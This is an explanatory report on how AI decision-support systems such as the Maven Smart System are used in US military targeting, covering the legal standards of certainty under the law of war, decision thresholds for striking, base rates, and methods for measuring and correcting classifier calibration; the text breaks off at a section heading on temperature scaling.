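# Calibration and reliability of AI in military decision support and targeting

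## What targeting software does and what a calibrated confidence is

Military targeting means choosing what to act against and in what order, and matching each target with a suitable weapon or other measure. Armed forces now do part of this work with decision support systems, software that gathers or interprets information or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), lists six functions of these systems. They take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user's role, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, give everyone the same body of knowledge, and connect directly to existing military systems. The study's examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the Maven Smart System, the US military's main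 AI-supported platform for intelligence and targeting.

Much of what targeting software shows its users is a guess. A model may label a shape in a satellite image a missile launcher when it is actually a truck, and the person reviewing it often has little time and no second view of the object. A confidence is the probability, given as a number or in words, that a system assigns to its own output being right. It can help the reviewer, but only if it matches how often the system is right, which is called calibration.

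### The make-up of the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced Google and built the present platform. Aalok Mehta, a researcher quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), described the platform as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and information about troops on both sides. By early 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every US combatant command held licences for Maven.

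The image-reading part consists of classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as part of an image, to one of a fixed set of categories. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, these models find and label possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and each target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. A data layer combines sources on one map. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. The newest part is a large language model, a type of generative model, which produces open-ended output such as text.

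The gain in speed is large. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures it cites in support measure time, staff and targets struck, not errors.

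### From a detection to an approved strike

US doctrine divides targeting into two categories by the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff has researched and written into a plan or an air tasking order, the schedule of air missions. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan but still meet the commander's criteria. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets, since planners can schedule strikes on most things that move. Some targets fit either category. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* describes one that the staff selected in advance but that was found by a sensor outside the plan and struck by an aircraft assigned elsewhere.

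The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services, divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the results. Within execution, dynamic targeting follows its own quick sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) contains the same phases and sequence. Deliberate and dynamic targeting require the same standards of diligence, though under time pressure the staff may know a target in less detail before the strike.

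Software does more in detection than in any other step of targeting. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account by one of the corps's targeting officers published by the Field Artillery Association, describes the practice in 2023. After a satellite pass, an algorithm searches imagery covering hundreds of kilometres for classes of equipment such as launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Analysts then accept or reject each detection, and developers use those verdicts to improve the model. Analysts review only what the algorithm has marked, so an object it misses gets no review unless somebody searches the image by hand.

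In the Joint Chiefs' scheme, a detection starts as an "emerging target". The staff may treat it as a potential target, discard it, enter it on the no-strike list of protected places and objects, or keep looking if they cannot yet classify it. To fix a potential target, the staff turn more sensors on it, and software can lay the new signals and images over the old ones. From this step the staff need a location precise enough for an attack, an estimate of how long the target will remain open to attack, and a positive identification, meaning one derived from observing and analysing the target's characteristics.

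Two checks come next, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the staff has described a target's function correctly. Vetting is optional, and the commander asks for it when the risk of a mistake or of civilian use is high. Its purpose is to make the uncertainty clear, and the result does not bind the commander. Validation checks whether a target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board usually validates planned targets, and the operations staff usually validates dynamic ones. At the 18th Airborne Corps, the staff worked from lists and standards that the commander had approved beforehand. Maven can help by showing friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map as the target, but people still make the legal judgement.

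Software again plays a large part when the staff matches a weapon to the target. An algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Specialists estimate the probability of the desired damage and the likely harm to civilians, and a lawyer advises the commander. Probabilities are therefore not new to targeting. The Joint Chiefs accept them as an aid but insist that when civilians may die, the decision cannot rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process".

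Approval is a human decision. The commander approves a ranked list of targets for planned strikes, and whoever holds the delegated authority approves the engagement for dynamic strikes. Certain sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval. Maven sends the request up the chain of command, passes the order to the firing unit and later stores the damage assessment. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

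In this sequence, the manual's main results are yes-or-no categories, such as whether the staff has positively identified a target or validated it. A detection that began with a confidence of 0.70 can therefore reach the commander under the same label as one that began with 0.99, unless someone reports the number with it.

### What the language model does

There is less evidence on the language model than on the classifiers, and its quality is mixed. The strongest evidence comes from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. They describe a tool for analysing uploaded documents, interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a kit for building functions on a language model without writing code. Another tool helps staff look up the policy on sharing intelligence with allies. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions until a dispute with the Pentagon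 in 2026 led to an order to replace it.

According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image classifiers. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, which are plan options that set out which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Palantir has demonstrated similar uses. In a 2023 demonstration of a future product, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. In a March 2026 example, drone detections flow to an assistant that recommends next steps. These demonstrations show what the software can do, but not how often a headquarters at war uses it that way.

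Anonymous statements are weaker still. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image classifiers, but nobody outside the agency can check this.

Sources also disagree on the central question of whether the language model helps to choose targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) presents Claude as an add-on. It argues that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model, and it cites the journalist Shashank Joshi's account that Claude does not directly recommend targets but coordinates other modules and simplifies the operator's work. The Washington Post, however, reported that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" in the war with Iran, though "AI tools" could also mean the classifiers. CSIS does not tie the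 algorithm that ranks strike assets to a language model either. On this evidence, the use of a language model to rank targets in combat is not well documented, though its use for summarising and answering questions is.

However, the distinction matters less than it seems, because a commander who reads a summary of forty reports relies on what it includes. If the summary omits the one report of families sheltering in a warehouse, the omission may affect the decision as much as a bad ranking would, and be harder to notice.

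### How each model arrives at an output

An image classifier turns the pixels of an image region into a score for each category. A common method, the softmax function, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the score for category *k* is *z*ₖ, its share is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If the categories are launcher, truck and radar, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs "launcher" with a confidence of 0.84. IBM's *Confidence score*, a help page for image-inspection software, gives the usual interpretation, that 0.75 means 75 percent confidence that the label is right. Users of that software can also set a minimum score to filter the detections.

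The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that reading, because the function produces numbers between 0 and 1 from any scores, including bad ones. The result also can't fall outside the fixed set of labels. If the vehicle is a school bus, and the developers provided no category for buses or for "none of these", the three shares still add up to 1 and one of the three military labels still gets the largest share.

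A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

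That product is the probability that the model will produce a particular string of words. If the correct answer to a question is that a convoy is heading north, the model might spread its probability over ten ways of phrasing this, at 0.08 each. Any single sentence then has a probability of 0.08, although the model will give the correct answer 80 percent of the time. Even the 0.80 is the chance that the model will write the claim, not the chance that the claim is true. If the reports it works from are out of date, it may write a false sentence nearly every time. If a user asks the model how sure it is, it produces an answer such as "90 percent" token by token, like the rest of its text.

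### Accuracy, calibration and reliability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. A system is well calibrated if, for every confidence *p* it uses, a share *p* of the outputs given that confidence are right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*. For example, 70% of the detections marked 0.70 should be correct, and 95% of those marked 0.95.

A system can be accurate but badly calibrated. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.99, and get 900 right. That accuracy of 90% may be very good for the task, but staff who trust the stated confidence will plan their checks for about 10 errors when there are 100.

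Conversely, a system can be perfectly calibrated but of little use. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the base rate (the share of examined objects that are what the staff is looking for) is 10 percent. A program that labels every vehicle "launcher" with a confidence of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, because one in ten of those labels is right. But an analyst cannot use those scores to decide which vehicles to look at first. To be useful, the program must also assign high confidence to most of the launchers and low confidence to most of the other vehicles.

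Both definitions apply only to outputs that someone can mark right or wrong, such as a vehicle label or a language model's answer to a factual question. A summary is harder to mark because it can be misleading as a whole even if every sentence is correct. A course of action often can't be marked because nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone. This is one reason methods developed for classifiers apply only partly to generative models.

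Reliability, a third property, is how consistently a system performs its task correctly under the conditions in which it is used. Probasco reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm's performance and worked with the developers to improve it. The invented figures below show how reliability and calibration can differ. Each classifier labels equal numbers of objects in clear weather and in cloud, and is right 90 percent of the time overall.

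| Classifier | Right in clear weather | Right in cloud | Confidence, clear / cloud | Reliable across weather | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.99 / 0.99 | Yes | No |
| B | 99% | 81% | 0.99 / 0.81 | No | Yes |
| C | 99% | 81% | 0.90 / 0.90 | No | Only on average |

Classifier B is less accurate in cloud, but its confidence falls too, so a reviewer knows when to look harder. Classifier C is more misleading, because a test that pools all weather will find it perfectly calibrated, yet in a cloudy week it will be wrong almost twice as often as its confidence implies. Calibration is always relative to a particular set of cases. Targeting staffs already know this caution from weapons data, where the Joint Chiefs warn against assuming that an effectiveness estimate made for one set of circumstances applies broadly to others. A language model may answer the same question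 differently even under identical conditions, because it chooses tokens with some randomness.

A confidence also applies to only one question. A classifier's 0.90 may be the probability that an object is a launcher, but not that the launcher is the enemy's or that it will still be there when the weapon arrives. If these three conditions were independent and each had a probability of 0.90, the probability of all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A model can also recognise a building perfectly without giving any information about who is inside, as with the girls' school in Minab, Iran, which intelligence records had apparently not separated from the military base next door.

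## How sure an attacker must be before striking

A confidence of 0.90 may be ample for taking a second look at a vehicle but far too low for bombing a house. The required level depends on the law of war, the armed force's policy and the consequences of each kind of mistake. The legal rules contain no percentages, so someone has to decide how a classifier's confidence scores relate to them.

### Doubt and verification in Additional Protocol I

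The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law, which is binding because states generally follow it and consider it obligatory.

Under the Protocol, armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A missile launcher contributes by its nature. A warehouse contributes only if the enemy uses it or intends to use it, and an image of the roof may not show either. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

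Three articles deal with uncertainty. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

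The law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point, that the presumption about objects in Article 52(3) leaves out things that are not solely civilian to begin with, such as means of transport and communication facilities. A vehicle that may be either a truck or a launcher would therefore fall outside the presumption, though the people in it still come under Article 50(1).

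Verification is a separate duty because an attacker can be free of doubt for a bad reason. An outdated database entry may raise no doubt in anyone who reads it, as may have happened with the school in Minab. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, meaning what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, so a headquarters with drones overhead and a week to spare must check more than a platoon under fire.

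A literal reading of Article 50(1) would rule out an attack on anyone whose status was in the slightest doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts long-standing state practice. They reviewed the negotiating records and found that the delegates never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. For example, the conference rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to protect a person until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act.

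Later statements point to a standard of reasonableness. A commentary by three participants in the conference requires attackers to act honestly on the information they have, not on speculation. Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in 2009 that the standard must reflect the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that an error would do. Michael Schmitt, in his Articles of War post, also cites a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. The standard leaves open what a reasonable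 attacker would need to know in a particular case.

### The US Law of War Manual and its 2023 revision

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives legal guidance to all US forces. Its first edition, in 2015, rejected any legal presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. It did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Adil Haque, a law professor, objected on the website Just Security that the Manual's examples of precautions did not even include verifying the target. The Army's 1956 field manual had already required attackers to take all reasonable steps to verify targets.

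In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and revised its Law of War Manual. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a subsection on feasible ways to verify a target. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, described the presumption as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and said commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

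The presumption still allows US forces to attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. A footnote cautions against adopting the complex rules of evidence used in court.

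A Maven detection is part of the information available at the time, so it can help overcome the presumption. But a commander who does not know how often such detections are right cannot judge how much it helps.

Schmitt welcomed the revision as close to what careful forces already did. Nasu and Watts considered it broader than the Protocol, because US soldiers must start from the presumption even where there is no particular reason for doubt, and feared that soldiers would hesitate. They also consider it unsettled whether customary law contains such a presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found that the changes to the legal interpretation were significant but created confusion about how to implement them. In another post in the Articles of War series, a former military legal adviser argued that some doubt almost always exists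 in targeting, and that a lawyer must now tell a commander to presume that the target is a civilian without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Armed forces often add a policy standard to the requirements of the law, most commonly "reasonable certainty". According to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, the Joint Chiefs used these words to define positive identification in a methodology declassified in 2009, and Israel claimed to have met the same standard in the 2014 war in Gaza. The label "positively identified" therefore implies an unstated probability.

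"Near certainty" comes from US policy on strikes against terrorist suspects, mostly away from active battlefields. Successive presidents have changed what it covers.

| Rules | That the intended target is present | That no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, first term | Reasonable certainty | Near certainty |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
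| Trump, since January 2025 | First-term rules restored | First-term rules restored |

The entries for the first Trump term follow press accounts that Just Security relied on. The government released the rules with redactions after the ACLU and the New York Times sued. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* argued that the rules removed any meaningful constraint. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* describes the return to the stricter standard, and the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that President Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own.

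Just Security observes that "near certainty" has no long-established meaning, and that "reasonable certainty" could mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard for presence covers only whether a particular person is at the location. The staff must decide separately whether that person is a lawful target.

A president can also suspend or change such a policy, and a standard needs people to apply it. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian harm mitigation programme, and that the reaction might lead to its partial restoration. The cuts show how quickly a force can lose staff whose job was to prevent such deaths, though the order of events does not show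 that the cuts caused the deaths.

### Whether legal certainty can be a number

The lawyers in this debate disagree about whether the law should recognise definite levels of certainty at all, though none of them proposes a literal percentage. The disagreement matters in practice because classifiers produce confidence scores.

The best argument against a numerical threshold is that reasonable people need different amounts of evidence in different situations. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, quoted in Just Security, criticises even the phrase "reasonable certainty" because it suggests a fixed quantity of evidence. At a high headquarters with ample intelligence and time, he writes, reasonableness may come close to certainty, while a soldier who must decide at once, with few sources, needs much less. A single figure would either hardly ever let the soldier return fire or let the headquarters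 bomb a building on thin evidence. Schmitt and Schauss add that a fixed threshold ignores the balance between military necessity and humanity on which the rules rest. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept.

The best argument on the other side is that people cannot teach, apply or check a standard that nobody can state. This was the legal adviser's difficulty with the revised Manual. Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, proposes levels of certainty borrowed from US constitutional law on searches and seizures. Attackers would need reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. For irregular fighters far from active combat, they would need something like clear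 and convincing proof.

There is also a moral argument for requiring some minimum certainty. Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that if the required certainty depended only on a balance of interests, soldiers would sometimes be permitted to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. He would forbid any attack unless the soldier reasonably believes that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the danger from sparing the person falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they threaten nobody, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Less confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and the minimum is enough if they seem about to attack many more.

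Haque's later work, as Schmitt and Schauss describe it, adds that the evidence must not only clearly favor combatant status but also be sufficient to justify forming a belief at all. A confidence of 0.95 that software computes from one blurred frame might meet the first condition and fail the second.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's standard of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on what soldiers believe raises practical problems. Lawyers usually explain preponderance as "more likely than not", or a probability above 0.5, which is the closest this literature comes to a figure. The paper also rejects Haque's further requirement above the minimum, arguing that it double-counts the difference between killing and letting die.

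Merriam's argument defeats a single number for all operations, but it is much weaker against different numbers for different kinds of operation. Corn proposes roughly this, with verbal standards instead of numbers. Software also makes numbers hard to avoid. If a program shows only detections above a minimum score, someone has chosen that score, and if commanders and lawyers didn't, they are using the developer's default. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* goes further and argues that the use of AI is itself changing a body of law that has left commanders wide room for judgement. A modest solution is to set a numerical minimum for relying on a given tool in a given type of operation, and to leave the commander free to demand more. Testers can then check whether the tool meets the minimum, which they can't do when the standard is only "reasonable".

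### The cost threshold

Decision theory offers a way to choose the minimum certainty an attacker needs before striking. The following example is an illustration, not a statement of the law, which assigns no numerical weights to mistakes.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is what the attacker believes it to be. Missing a real target counts as 1 unit of harm, and a wrongful strike counts as *c* units. The expected harm from striking is *c* × (1 − *p*), because striking does harm only when the identification is wrong. The expected harm from holding fire is *p*, because holding fire does harm only when the target was real. Striking does less expected harm when *c* × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + 1). If a wrongful strike counts as nine times as harmful as a missed target, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

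| Weight of a wrongful strike against a missed target | Strike only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

Suppose a tool gives a target a confidence of 0.92. If that figure is accurate, striking has an expected loss of 9 × 0.08, or 0.72 units, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.92, so the attacker should strike. But if the tool is right only 70 percent of the time when it gives that confidence, the expected loss is 9 × 0.30, or 2.7 units, for striking and 0.7 for holding fire. An attacker who follows the rule using the tool's figure therefore chooses the option with almost four times the expected loss. In 100 such strikes, the staff would expect 8 mistakes but make 30.

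Small errors in confidence matter more as the threshold rises. A tool that gives a confidence of 0.99 but is right 97 percent of the time is wrong three times as often as its users expect. A force that sets strict thresholds therefore needs a tool that is especially well calibrated at high confidence, or a way to correct the tool's overconfidence.

Schmitt and Schauss published a formula with nearly the same structure. In their scheme, an attack is justified when the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the harm from a mistake multiplied by the probability of that harm. They break the probability of success into three factors: whether the identification is correct, whether the weapon destroys the target, and how closely the destruction leads to the wider effect. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a real target and a mistaken one, that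 factor cancels out. The condition becomes

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *n* × *V*)

where *H* is the harm from a mistake, *V* is the value of the desired effect and *n*, between 0 and 1, is the link between destroying the target and achieving that effect. With *H* = 9, *V* = 1 and *n* = 1, the result is again 0.9. If killing a commander would disrupt the enemy only half as much as planners hope, because a deputy is ready to take over, *n* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.95. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of an attack exactly.

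The formula can permit the kind of strike that worries Haque. If planners value a target at four times the harm from a mistake, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the formula permits an attack on someone who is 80 percent likely to be a civilian. A floor of 0.5 prevents this by requiring a probability above both 0.5 and the formula's threshold. Haque's claim that killing is worse than letting die is a reason to give wrongful strikes the greater weight in the formula from the start.

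In practice, an attacker can also look again before deciding whether to strike. If the confidence of 0.92 in the earlier example is well calibrated, another drone pass would settle what the object is, but a real target would have a 20 percent chance of escaping in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.92 × 0.20, or about 0.18 units, compared with 0.72 for striking at once. An attacker may therefore do better to check first even when the confidence is above the threshold. The reasoning behind the legal duty of feasible verification is similar, although the duty does not depend on such a calculation.

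### What "90 percent accurate" leaves out

To use any of these thresholds, the attacker needs the probability that a flagged object is a target. Manufacturers and test reports often give a different figure, the share of real targets that the detector finds. The two figures can differ greatly when targets are rare.

A hypothetical detector searches 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else, so it flags 90 launchers and 495 other objects. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are launchers, is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are launchers, the same detector flags 900 launchers and 450 other objects, so its precision is 67 percent.

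| | 100 launchers | 1,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Other objects flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 100 |
| Precision | 15% | 67% |
| Share of all 10,000 objects handled correctly | 95% | 95% |

The two columns show the same detector at base rates of 1 percent and 10 percent. The share of all objects classified correctly is nearly the same in both, because most objects are not launchers and the detector correctly does not flag most of them. In the first area, a program that never flagged anything would classify even more objects correctly, 99 percent, but would miss every launcher.

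A claim that a detector is "90 percent accurate" could therefore mean that it finds 90 percent of the launchers, that it classifies 90 percent of all objects correctly, or that 90 percent of its flags are right. Only the last gives the probability that a flagged object is a launcher. Anyone who hears the claim should ask how often the detector flags harmless objects and how common launchers are where the force will use it. For nine in ten flags to be right in the first area, the detector could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 other objects, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

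Further evidence can quickly raise the probability that a flagged object is a launcher. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates and examines only the 585 flagged objects. If the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated, the second confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Precision rises from 15 percent to about 77 percent, but nine more launchers are missed. If both sensors mistake the same kind of long truck for a launcher, the second also confirms most of the false alarms, and its agreement adds little evidence. Staff therefore need to know whether the sensors make the same mistakes before counting two matching detections as two pieces of evidence.

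A detector's confidence scores can also lose their calibration when a force moves to an area with a different base rate. Suppose developers tested the detector in the area with 1,000 launchers and gave each flag a confidence of 0.67, which matched the share of flags that were right there. In the area with 100 launchers, flags with that confidence are right only 15 percent of the time. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of use and the data on which a model was trained or tested. It can happen even if every launcher and truck looks exactly as it did in the test.

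## Measuring and correcting a classifier's confidence

Anyone who sets a minimum confidence for a tool needs to know how often the tool is right at a given confidence level. For a classifier, there is a well-established way to measure this. Testers collect images that the developers did not use in training, label them correctly, run the classifier on them and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. If the classifier is consistently overconfident, a simple adjustment to its confidence scores often removes most of the discrepancy. The procedure depends on the test images resembling those the classifier will process in the field, which is often not the case in war.

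### Where overconfidence comes from

A classifier can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the earlier softmax example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for launcher, truck and radar gave "launcher" a share of 0.84. If further training doubles the scores to 6, 2 and 0, that share rises to 0.98, but the classifier still picks the same label because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

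Training pushes classifiers toward overconfidence. Developers usually train them to minimise the log loss, which is −ln(*p*) for each image, where *p* is the share that the classifier gives to the correct label. A share of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a share of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. Once the classifier labels nearly all of its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making its scores more extreme. This does no harm on the training images it labels correctly, but it produces confident mistakes on new images that the classifier gets wrong.

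Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made this problem widely known with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network called a ResNet, using small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence was close to its accuracy. In other experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when developers used less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what caused the overconfidence, but one training run suggests that a network can gain accuracy at the expense of good probabilities. Late in that run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss, which measures the quality of the probabilities, got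 worse.

Some later networks did not follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers, which use a design first developed for language. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar kinds of images. Even a 300-fold increase in training data made no consistent difference. The researchers suspect that a network's architecture matters most, but they did not establish why. A buyer therefore cannot infer a military classifier's calibration from its age, its size or the amount of imagery it was trained on, and still has to measure it.

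### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Testers check a classifier's confidence by grouping detections with similar confidence and counting how many in each group are right. They cannot check a confidence of 0.95 from a single detection, because its label is either right or wrong. The table gives an invented result for 1,000 detections.

| Confidence | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
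|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of detections that are correct against the classifier's confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three points here lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many detections each point represents, so a large gap may be based on only a few.

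The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*accuracy*ₘ − *confidence*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of detections in group *m* and *N* is the total. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13, so the classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy by 13 percentage points on average.

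A small average error can hide a large gap in one group. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 0.15 here. A force that strikes only on very confident detections needs to know the gap in the highest-confidence group, even if the average error across thousands of low-confidence detections is small.

The Brier score measures something broader. For right-or-wrong results, it is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

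Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in detection *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the detection is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A correct detection with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 1,000 detections in the example score about 0.221.

Replacing every confidence in the example with 0.68, the classifier's overall accuracy, would reduce the expected calibration error to zero, but the confidences would no longer distinguish good detections from bad ones. The Brier score would still improve slightly, from 0.221 to about 0.218, because the classifier's overconfidence worsened the score more than its ability to tell strong detections from weak ones improved it. Testers should report both measures, because confidences that don't help separate good detections from bad ones can still have a low calibration error.

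Real confidence values rarely fall into three neat groups, so testers have to choose the boundaries, and their choice affects the result. Suppose a group covers 0.90 to 1.00. Half of its detections have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98 percent of the time, and half have 0.98 and are right 92 percent of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.95, so the group looks perfectly calibrated, although each detection's confidence is off by 0.06. Narrower groups avoid this problem but contain few cases. If a group has ten detections, each with a true 80 percent chance of being right, exactly eight will be right only about 30 percent of the time, so the tester will usually find a gap where there is none. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of groups could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration.

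Small samples are a serious problem at the strict thresholds that lethal decisions may call for. If a classifier is right 97 percent of the time, chance alone will typically move its measured accuracy by about one percentage point in a test of 300 confident detections, so the test can only just distinguish 97 percent from 99 percent. Successive frames from one video are not independent, so a thousand frames of the same parked truck are closer to one test than to a thousand.

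The labels also have to be more accurate than the classifier. Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven came out in 2026, told The Wire China that the project first relied on military volunteers, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. If 3 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear right only about 97 percent of the time, so the test cannot confirm a threshold of 0.99.

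### Correcting confidence with a temperature

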